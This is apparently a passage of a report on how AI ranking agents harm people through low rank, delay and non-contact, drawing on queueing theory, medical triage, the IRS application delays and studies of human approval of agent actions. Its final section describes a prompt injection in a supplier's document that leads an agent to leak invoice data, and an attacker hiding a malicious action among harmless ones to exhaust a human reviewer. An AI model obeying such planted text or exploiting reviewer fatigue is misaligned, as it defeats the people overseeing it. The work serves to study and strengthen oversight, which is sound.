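An agent can avoid all these effects by scoring each application separately and sorting the scores afterwards, so that the order of the files has no influence. But this does not correct scores that are systematically too low for some people.

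### A health score and the offer of extra care

The best-known example of such a score comes from American healthcare. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a study of commercial software that helped hospitals choose patients for a care programme. The programme gave people with complex health needs more attention from trained staff. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

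The researchers compared the scores with patients' medical records at a large teaching hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The score predicted cost reasonably accurately for both groups, but the hospital was using it to measure need.

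The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could enrol patients who had not qualified automatically, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the disparity. Changing what the software predicted worked much better. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to combine predictions of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

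In this case, patients further down the ranking didn't get an offer, and they had no reason to suspect that a score was involved. Because nobody refused them anything, an approval gate on denials would have had nothing to review in all the years the software was in use.

### Two equally needy groups

A small difference in average scores is enough to produce a noticeable gap in who gets appointments. Suppose the housing office's 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of 500 with equal need. The agent's scores are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1. The first group has a mean of 0 and the second a mean of −0.25, perhaps because its members write shorter applications. The 200 applicants with the highest scores get appointments.

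Let c be the lowest score that earns an appointment, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that 1 − Φ(c) is the share of the first group scoring above c. Members of the second group need to be 0.25 further above their own group's mean to reach the same score. Since 20% of all applicants get an appointment:

½ [1 − Φ(c)] + ½ [1 − Φ(c + 0.25)] = 0.20

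The solution is c ≈ 0.723. The selection rates are then 1 − Φ(0.723) ≈ 23.5% for the first group and 1 − Φ(0.973) ≈ 16.5% for the second. With 500 people in each group, the first gets 117 appointments and the second gets 83. A fair ordering would have given each group about 100, so the agent's ranking moved about 17 appointments from the second group to the first without the agent issuing any denials.

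Someone would have to compare the groups' selection rates to notice this, because it would be hard to see in individual cases. If a reviewer took one applicant at random from each group, the one from the first group would have the higher score 57% of the time, which is not far from a coin toss. If the reviewer had to approve every offer, they would see 200 offers to people who needed help, and each would look justified.

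The same difference in scores matters more when there is less to go round:

| Appointments available | First group | Second group | Second group's rate relative to the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 417 | 383 | 92% |
| 200 | 117 | 83 | 70% |
| 20 | 13 | 7 | 54% |

This happens because a small shift in a bell curve changes the far tail proportionally more than the middle. An office that tested its ranking in a month with plenty of appointments could conclude that the groups fared almost equally, then see the gap widen after a budget cut even though the agent hadn't changed.

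These figures assume that the groups are equally needy. If the second group needed less help, 83 appointments might be right. The housing office can't use the scores to check this, because their accuracy is what is in question. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias only because they had medical records that measured health separately from cost. The housing office would need a comparable check, such as having experienced caseworkers interview a sample of applicants without seeing their scores.

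It is also hard to predict which group will lose out. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 language models on hiring for 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Experiments with other tasks have not always agreed, and the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and how the job description is worded.

### From shoppers to caseworkers

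None of the experiments above used caseworkers or clinicians, who might read a ranked list quite differently from someone booking a hotel. This matters when staff choose from the list, but hardly at all when the software itself applies a cutoff, as in the housing office. The figures of 117 and 83 there don't depend on how anyone reads the list.

The position effect may be smaller among caseworkers. A shopper can stop after finding one acceptable hotel, while a caseworker may have a duty to look at every file. If caseworkers do examine every file, e(k) is 1 throughout the list and one source of the position effect disappears. Caseworkers also have more information about each person than a searcher has about a web page, and they may have to justify their choices. The effect in the TaskRabbit experiment was smaller over four choices, which also suggests a smaller effect for caseworkers with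 many places to fill, since they must read well down the list.

But professional experience may help less than one would hope. Academics skimmed the NBER's email much as other subscribers did. In the résumé experiment, people with more hiring experience did not seem to resist biased recommendations any better, although this finding was exploratory and few participants were professional recruiters. The doctors in Obermeyer's study had medical training and access to the patient, but they still left most of the disparity in place. Caseworkers' lists can also run to hundreds of names, far longer than a page of hotels, and the NBER results suggest that longer lists make first place more valuable.

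It seems reasonable to expect the direction of the effect to carry over, but not its size. A figure such as six percentage points for the top five hotels is a poor guide to how many more families a housing officer would help from the top of a list.

The harm from a low rank also falls on different people. In the Expedia study, the main concern was the shopper. Ursu estimated that ranking hotels by how well they suit customers would almost double the benefit shoppers get from the site. A hotel in 25th place loses some bookings, but few people would call that a serious wrong. In casework, the people on the list are the ones who need help, so a mistaken low rank is more serious. Ranking them by need can still be far better than taking them at random, because it directs scarce appointments to those who would suffer most without them.

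An office can measure the position effect among its own staff at little expense. Many applicants' scores will be too close for the differences to mean anything, and the office can list those applicants in random order without treating anyone unfairly. After a few months, it can check whether staff helped the applicants listed first more often than those listed last.

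## How delay and non-contact harm people without a refusal

In the housing office, people with a low rank get no appointment, while in offices that eventually reach everyone, they wait longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to calculate the extra wait, which can be long even when an office has enough staff for all its cases. Some people are never contacted, so they have no waiting time to measure.

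### Waiting times with two priority classes

Consider an office with one caseworker, who decides one case at a time and always finishes a case before starting another. An agent labels each new case urgent or routine, and the caseworker turns to a routine case only when no urgent one is waiting. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, and Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, derive the average wait in each class by adding up everything that a new arrival has to wait for. The derivation uses these quantities:

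- λ₁ and λ₂ are the average numbers of urgent and routine cases that arrive per day, at random times.
- S is the average number of days it takes to decide a case.
- r₁ = λ₁S and r₂ = λ₂S are the loads, meaning the shares of the caseworker's time that urgent and routine cases take up. Together they must come to less than 1.
- W₀ is the average time a new arrival waits for the caseworker to finish the case in hand, counting zero if the caseworker is free.
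- W₁ and W₂ are the average times that urgent and routine cases wait before the caseworker starts on them.

An urgent case waits for the case in hand and for the urgent cases ahead of it. By a general result known as Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals their arrival rate times their average wait. So λ₁W₁ urgent cases are ahead, and the caseworker needs r₁W₁ days to decide them:

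W₁ = W₀ + r₁W₁, which gives W₁ = W₀ / (1 − r₁)

A routine case waits for the case in hand, for the urgent cases already there, and for the routine cases ahead of it. It also waits for every urgent case that arrives in the meantime. Over W₂ days, λ₁W₂ of these turn up and take r₁W₂ days of work:

W₂ = W₀ + r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + r₁W₂

Substituting the formula for W₁ and solving for W₂ gives:

W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r₁ − r₂))

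Without priorities, everyone would wait W₀ / (1 − r₁ − r₂). The extra factor of 1 − r₁ in the routine formula accounts for the added wait from being overtaken.

Suppose a case takes one day on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Each class has a load of 0.45, so nine cases arrive every ten days and the caseworker is busy 90% of the time. Under this distribution, a case in progress needs one more day on average, however long the caseworker has already spent on it. A new arrival finds the caseworker busy 90% of the time, so W₀ is 0.9 days. The first row of the table shows the resulting waits in days, and the second shows the waits if both loads rise to 0.475.

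| Caseworker's time in use | Everyone, first come, first served | Urgent cases, with priority | Routine cases, with priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 1.8 | 36.2 |

With priorities, a routine case waits ten times as long as an urgent one, although the office has time for both. The second row is more worrying because about 6% more applications add only a few hours to the urgent wait but more than double the routine one. A manager who monitored only urgent cases would hardly notice the change.

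Giving urgent cases priority adds little to the routine wait when few cases are urgent. If only a tenth of the cases were urgent, the routine wait at 90% load would rise from 9.0 days to 9.9.

### Where the saved time comes from

In the example, urgent cases wait 7.4 days less and routine cases 7.4 days more. Kleinrock (1965) proved a general version of this result in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. The sum of each class's average wait multiplied by its load is the same under every order of service that the law covers. Here the sum is 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.45 × 16.4 = 8.1 with priorities and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 without them.

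*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a very short proof that reordering a single server's queue doesn't change the total waiting time when each customer's wait is weighted by their service time. Suppose customers p and q, with service times Rp and Rq, are next to each other in the queue. If q goes first instead of p, then p waits longer by Rq and q waits less by Rp. When each change is weighted by that customer's own service time, p's total rises by Rp × Rq and q's falls by the same amount. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so the weighted total stays the same.

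The law holds if no caseworker sits idle while a case is waiting, the order of service doesn't affect when cases arrive or how long they take, and caseworkers don't interrupt a case once they have started it. With several servers, it is not quite exact. Dijkstra's counterexample has two servers and three customers who arrive together, needing one, one and two units of time. The weighted total is 1 if the long job starts at once and 2 if it has to wait.

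Priorities can still reduce harm. The law conserves waiting time but not harm, because a day's delay hurts some people far more than others. Odoni's lecture includes the rule for minimising the total harm from delay, which is to rank classes by the harm a day's wait does divided by the average time a case takes. If a day of waiting does five units of harm in an urgent case and one in a routine case, serving people in order of arrival produces about 24 units of harm a day. Putting urgent cases first reduces this to 11.

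The benefit depends on the labels being right, though. If the agent got every label backwards, the daily harm would be about 38 units, well above the level with no agent. A single mistake also harms the person concerned, because someone whose urgent case the agent files as routine waits 16.4 days on average, instead of nine in a plain queue.

### Starvation

Both formulas assume that the office can keep up. If it can't, the lowest-ranked people bear the entire shortfall, which computer scientists call starvation. Suppose each class has a load of 0.6, so that 1.2 days of work arrive every day. Urgent cases still wait a steady 2.5 days on average, by Odoni's formula for overloaded queues. Routine cases get the remaining 40% of the caseworker's time, and their backlog grows by one case every five days. After a year the backlog is about 73 cases, and a new routine case can expect to wait six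 months. A class ranked below routine would get none of the caseworker's time.

The housing office is much more overloaded than this, with 1,000 applications a month for 200 appointments. If new applicants resemble old ones, enough high-scoring people will apply each month to fill every appointment, and somebody with a middling score will never get one, however long they wait. Serving people in order of arrival would leave the shortage in place and make everyone wait longer and longer, which may well be worse if some of them are about to lose their homes.

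### Scans that the software passes over

Hospitals already run queues of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI triage products for medical images, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025). Most of these products look for one urgent condition and move suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's list, so the other scans wait longer.

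*Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), by another FDA team, models one such product for a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and needs ten minutes per scan. One scan in ten shows the condition. The software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 11% of the rest, which is typical of products on the market. Without the software, everyone would wait 40 minutes. With it, patients who have the condition wait about 36 minutes less on average.

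The model also makes it possible to work out what happens to the others. It assumes that the radiologist breaks off whenever a flagged scan arrives, so its formulas differ a little from those above. Unflagged scans wait about 49 minutes instead of 40, and flagged ones about two. To get the average for patients who have the condition, Thompson and colleagues weight these waits by the software's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches:

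W(condition) = 0.95 × W(flagged) + 0.05 × W(unflagged) ≈ 0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49 ≈ 4 minutes

More than half of those four minutes comes from the one patient in twenty whom the software misses. An average can therefore look good even when a few very sick people wait longer than they would have without triage.

Ranking can shorten the average wait for urgent cases but lengthen the longest waits. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays, using a Hamburg hospital's real arrival and reporting times. Software ranked them by eight findings, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the most urgent. The average time to a report fell from 80 to 36 minutes for a collapsed lung and rose from 80 to 114 minutes for normal X-rays. The longest time for a collapsed lung rose from 890 to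 1,178 minutes, because the software missed some cases and put them at the end of the queue. It fell to 979 minutes when scans that had waited past a set limit were moved to the front.

Tuning the software to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs didn't shorten the longest wait, which reached 1,293 minutes. At that setting, it also flagged a fifth of the X-rays without a collapsed lung. A maximum is an unreliable statistic because it depends on a single scan, but the result went in the same direction for nearly every finding. A longer queue at night or over a weekend would make such misses more dangerous. In the simulation, the radiologist cleared the whole list once a day, so no scan could wait indefinitely.

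The effect looks milder in real hospital data. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest scans from the University of Chicago, taken before and after the hospital introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to a report for scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the theory, since reordering a short queue saves little time.

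The Chicago study compared turnaround only for patients who had a clot. Scans with a clot made up about 0.3% of everything those radiologists read, so if the conservation law roughly holds, the 22 minutes saved on those scans probably delayed the other patients by only a few seconds each.

The effect on waiting times changes when a hospital runs several software products at once. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans with three dangerous conditions: a blocked artery, bleeding around the brain, and bleeding between the brain and the skull's inner lining. They treated bleeding around the brain as the second most urgent, but the simulated hospital had software for only the other two conditions. Patients with bleeding around the brain therefore fell behind patients with a less urgent condition. The delay was about the same whether the hospital grouped all flagged scans together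 or ranked them by urgency.

Patients with bleeding around the brain waited less when the software for the other kind of bleeding raised more false alarms, because some of those alarms moved them forward by accident. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured the delay to patients outside a product's target group. Their results come from calculation and simulation with one radiologist, and they had no hospital data to check the results against. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. An agent that recognises eviction notices but not domestic violence would push victims of violence down the list without assessing their need as low.

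Software can also avoid the trade-off by reducing the work. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes eight radiologists in a Singapore hospital who used an AI-sorted list together with a tool that drafts reports. The median time spent on an X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Average turnaround fell by about 90% in every category, including normal X-rays, which were at the bottom of the list. The conservation law doesn't apply here because the cases took less time.

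The Singapore figures probably overstate the software's benefit. The radiologists read the same 1,054 X-rays twice, always first without the software and then with it, and turnaround time was counted from the start of a reporting session, not from the patient's scan. Still, if an agent saves caseworkers enough time, even the people it ranks last can get a faster answer than before.

### 296 applications and no denials

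An office can also do serious harm by delay without AI. In 2010, staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began setting aside certain applications for tax-exempt status because they might involve election campaigning. The concern was legitimate, since charities may not take part in campaigns and "social welfare" organisations may do so only if it isn't their main activity. But the staff selected applications by looking for the names "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", all associated with conservative groups, and later for views such as concern about government debt.

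According to TIGTA (2013), the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, a team of specialists, at first just one person, took over the cases in April 2010 and asked a technical unit in Washington for help. In October the team stopped work to wait for that help, having closed none of the 40 cases it had begun. The manager in charge thought work was continuing and emailed several times to ask about the request, but no formal system tracked it. The team did nothing on the cases for 13 months, until draft guidance arrived in November 2011.

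In January 2012 the specialists began sending letters that demanded more information within two or three weeks. Of the 170 organisations that received these letters, 98 got questions that TIGTA judged unnecessary, such as ones about their donors. After complaints in the press, the IRS gave the team a two-day workshop in May and had two people review each case. The team had approved six applications by then, and it approved another 102 by December.

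On 17 December 2012, the 296 cases that TIGTA reviewed stood as follows:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 108 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 28 |
| Denied | 0 |
| Still open, after 206 to 1,138 days | 160 |

A rule requiring a senior official to sign every denial would never have applied, yet the applicants had lost a good deal. Some had waited through two election cycles. Donors may hesitate to give to a charity whose status is uncertain, and TIGTA noted that some groups may have delayed planned work. Organisations that went ahead risked owing back taxes if the IRS eventually turned them down.

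The open cases had been waiting for 574 days on average, while the IRS took an average of 238 days to complete other applications that needed extra information. Leaving out the cases the team had already approved makes the gap look larger, but counting only the wait so far in the open cases makes it look smaller. All but two of the open cases had already been waiting for more than 238 days.

The IRS also selected the delayed applications poorly. TIGTA agreed that most of the 296 showed signs of significant campaign activity, but it found no such signs in 91. It also estimated that the IRS had failed to send the team about 185 other applications that did show them. TIGTA did not assess whether any group deserved tax-exempt status, so its audit doesn't show how many would have been refused under a prompt and fair process.

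This delay did not give anyone else faster service either, as a delay in a priority queue would. The conservation law depends on work never stopping while cases are waiting, and here work stopped for more than a year.

The only remedy for applicants was a lawsuit, which a charity can bring against the IRS to get a decision after 270 days without an answer. By the end of May 2012, 32 of the 89 charity applications met the conditions for suing, but none of those groups had sued when the auditors finished their fieldwork. TIGTA doesn't explain why, but suing is expensive, and a group that still hopes for approval has some reason not to antagonise the people who will decide.

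The affair became a political scandal, in which one side saw a campaign against conservatives and the other saw clumsy management that affected all kinds of groups. TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) examined 17 other criteria from the IRS's lists and training materials, chosen largely on suggestions from congressional staff of both parties. They included "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN Successors" (offshoots of a left-leaning community organisation). The auditors found 146 political cases that the IRS had selected using these criteria, or at least processed while the criteria were in use. The table shows how long some of the groups waited.

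| Criterion | Cases | Under 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 61 | 53 | 7 | 1 |
| Healthcare Legislation | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ACORN Successors | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| We the People | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Occupy | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All 17 criteria | 146 | 80 | 37 | 29 |

Left-leaning groups also faced long delays, but fewer of them were affected. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) reports that the other criteria affected far fewer organisations than were in the 2013 audit. In July 2012, the IRS reviewed the names of 199 social welfare organisations among the original cases. About three-quarters seemed conservative and fewer than ten seemed liberal or progressive. A bipartisan Senate committee report in 2015 reached a similar view and described management failures that also hurt some groups on the left.

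The 2017 audit could not fully settle the matter because the IRS had kept a list of selected cases for only one of the 17 criteria. The auditors had to search the case system for likely names, and could confirm that a criterion had led to selection in only 83 of the 146 cases. If an office's agent sorts cases without recording why, its auditors would face much the same problem. The IRS has since abolished the lists of criteria and, by its own account, cleared the backlog.

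### What silence conceals

Applicants to the IRS knew they had applied and received no reply, but people an agent chooses not to contact may not know they could have been contacted. Even someone who applies for a job and gets no reply can rarely tell why, since most employers ignore most applicants.

Researchers get round this with paired audits. They write two applications of equal quality, put a different kind of name on each, send both to the same employer and count the replies. With enough pairs, chance differences even out, leaving the effect of the name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. About 25% of applicants with distinctively white names heard back, against about 23% with distinctively Black names. The gap varied widely between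 companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

Public offices show a similar pattern. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2019) emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local offices in the United States, including school districts, libraries and sheriffs, and randomly varied the sender's name. Emails from senders with white-sounding names got an answer 72% of the time, and those from senders with Black-sounding names almost four percentage points less often. Replies to Black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial.

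These figures show why no single case can reveal the harm. Of 100 applicants with Black names in the employment study, about 77 hear nothing. If they had had white names, 75 would still have heard nothing, assuming that a white name never causes anyone to miss a reply. The name therefore explains only about one in forty of the non-replies, and neither the applicant nor the employer can tell which one. In the study of public offices it explains about one in eight, which is much more, but an inspector still couldn't identify the harm in any particular file.

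Small samples are unlikely to reveal a small gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 25% and 23% at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need around 7,000 applications with each kind of name, or somewhat fewer if the applications were well paired. A reviewer who checked 50 of an agent's unanswered applications a month would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

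Auditing software is easier because an office can rerun its agent on the same file under another name. A language model's output varies between runs, so each version of the file needs several runs. The test also has to cover the whole process, including whether the agent sends the message, because a fair score at the start doesn't guarantee a fair follow-up three weeks later.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method on several language models that decided whom to interview. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier, sparser tests. When the researchers added realistic details such as the company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black over white candidates.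 Among human employers, the racial gap runs the other way.

### No data on the people passed over

When an agent wrongly passes people over, there are often no results that would show the mistake and let the office retrain the agent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*, and their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if the judge releases that person. If the judge keeps someone in jail who would have turned up, nothing happens to show the mistake.

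Suppose caseworkers in the housing office record after each appointment whether the person was about to lose their home. In a typical month, 160 of the 200 people they see are in that position, which makes the agent look good. But the records contain nothing on the other 800, so the office's data would be the same whether 5% or 30% of them were also about to lose their homes. At 5%, the agent found 160 of 200 urgent cases, but at 30% it found 160 of 400 and left 240 people in danger.

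Retraining on those data could make matters worse. When the agent gives an appointment to someone who didn't need it, a caseworker notices, and the next version learns to rank similar people lower. No such correction follows when it passes over someone in desperate need. A group that looks unpromising in its first few appointments may get so few afterwards that the agent never receives evidence to the contrary.

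Stalling can also produce misleading data. The IRS recorded 28 applications as withdrawn by the applicant. If a group gave up because it had waited two years, "withdrawn" is accurate, but software trained on such records could learn that similar groups tend not to be serious. A housing applicant who stops answering messages may have found a home, or may have lost both their home and their phone.

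Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by using differences between judges. If courts assign cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the people whom only the lenient judges release provide some of the missing outcomes. An office with several caseworkers could use a similar method if they chose applicants independently, but not if one agent made all the choices in the same way. Outside records can also help, as medical records did in Obermeyer's study.

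Otherwise the office has to see some of the people the agent would have passed over. It could reserve ten of its 200 monthly appointments for applicants drawn at random from the other 800. After a year it would have met 120 of them. If 36 were about to lose their homes, the office could estimate that 30% of those passed over were in the same position, give or take about eight points, and would know that its ranking was failing badly. However, each month ten people just above the cutoff would lose their places to the draw, and some of them may need help more than the people who replace them.

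## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The housing office's gate on denials protects applicants only if the caseworker reads the denials before signing them. Research from 2026 suggests that people approve most of what agents ask for, often without much thought, which is a good reason to ask them less often. But that research covers only requests that people saw, and the agent never makes a request about most of the office's applicants.

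### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

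OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes most of its actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 crossed the sandbox's boundary. Each of these would have interrupted a person, but a second AI model reviewed them instead and refused seven.

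If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of requests, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To measure care, researchers have to plant requests that a reviewer ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

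These testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result when it was making the classifier the default. Part of the decline could reflect that people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. Still, the overall figure is so low that few testers can have been reading closely.

This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean growing trust. Uninformative prompts also weaken review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the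 prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

### The case for asking less often

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a gate that fires too often can make an office less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action in the ℓ-th request of a session is:

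r(ℓ) = max( 0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C) )

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th and is one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, which software had scored for risk. With a C of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72% of actions.

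An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a C of 25, a gate that sent most routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a more selective gate, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. All these results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people.

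The same curve shows that a narrow gate works better than reviewing everything only if it includes enough of the mistakes. Suppose a caseworker with a C of 25 could review up to 100 files a day, ten of which contain a mistake. If the office sends only 25 files and they include six of the mistakes, the caseworker catches all six. If it sends all 100 in random order, the caseworker catches 5.6 on average, for four times the work. But if the 25 files include only five of the mistakes, reviewing all 100 works slightly better. A gate that covers only denials misses anyone whom the agent ranked too low and then ignored. Limited attention is a reason to send the caseworker few files, but not to choose only the denials.

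People who receive fewer approval requests don't automatically review each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked about all 18 actions allowed 40.3% of those seven. Participants who saw only ten requests, including all seven, allowed 46.1%.

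The study took about 11 minutes, probably too little time for fatigue to build up, so it doesn't rule out a benefit over a working day. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent back to them.

People seem to judge better when they can see what an action will lead to. Among Yan's participants who reviewed everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections will be matters of taste, but users evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command.

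Gates on explicit negative actions have the advantage that a reviewer can check each action on its own. A denial names one applicant and gives a reason, which a caseworker can check against the file and the office's rules. To check a rank of 600, the caseworker would have to compare that applicant with the 599 ranked above. Explicit actions still leave room for disagreement. Turan had an AI model label the 125 coding actions in the role of three reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

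### Showing reviewers the consequence

A reviewer can also approve a harmful action because the prompt shows only its last step. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise tasks and software checks single operations, while harm builds up across many of them. A user could approve 47 steps in a row without anyone asking what the steps would lead to.

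*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval prompt designed to address this, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The ledger shows the user's original instruction and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment contains data from the raw invoices. The reviewer can follow links to check the events behind that statement.

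The researchers tested the ledger against three other prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
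| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The added benefit of the ledger over the log is less certain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

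Better prompts also take time to review. At 33 seconds each, 800 denials would take a caseworker more than seven hours, and a real housing file takes longer to read than a test scenario. Hossain and colleagues note that half of their test requests were malicious. In ordinary work, where violations are rare, reviewers may get used to approving everything.

The study tested only harmful actions, not omissions. A similar prompt in the housing office could show the caseworker that an offer would use the last appointment while needier applicants were still waiting.

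### When no alert appears

Researchers who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make with an unreliable aid. One is the error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

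In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because an automated aid gave no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied this with students in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that flagged events but missed six that were visible on the instruments. Students with the aid missed about 41% of those six events, compared with about 3% for students without it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, similarly found that when the software left a cancer unmarked, mammogram readers who used it were less likely to catch the cancer than those who worked without it.

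More recent AI can have the same effect. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), radiologists checking for lung cancer had a false-negative rate of 2.7% without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the version of the experiment. These figures may overstate the effect of a missing alert, because an explicit report that an image is clear is a stronger signal than no alert.

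*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing how reviewers respond when nothing is flagged. Second readers saw any marks that a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, had left on a mammogram. They missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had marked it, and in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reader had not. Unmarked cancers are probably harder to see, so the missing mark probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The second readers were also about twice as likely to correct a mistake by the AI as one by a colleague, but mainly because they dismissed marks that the AI had placed on healthy tissue.

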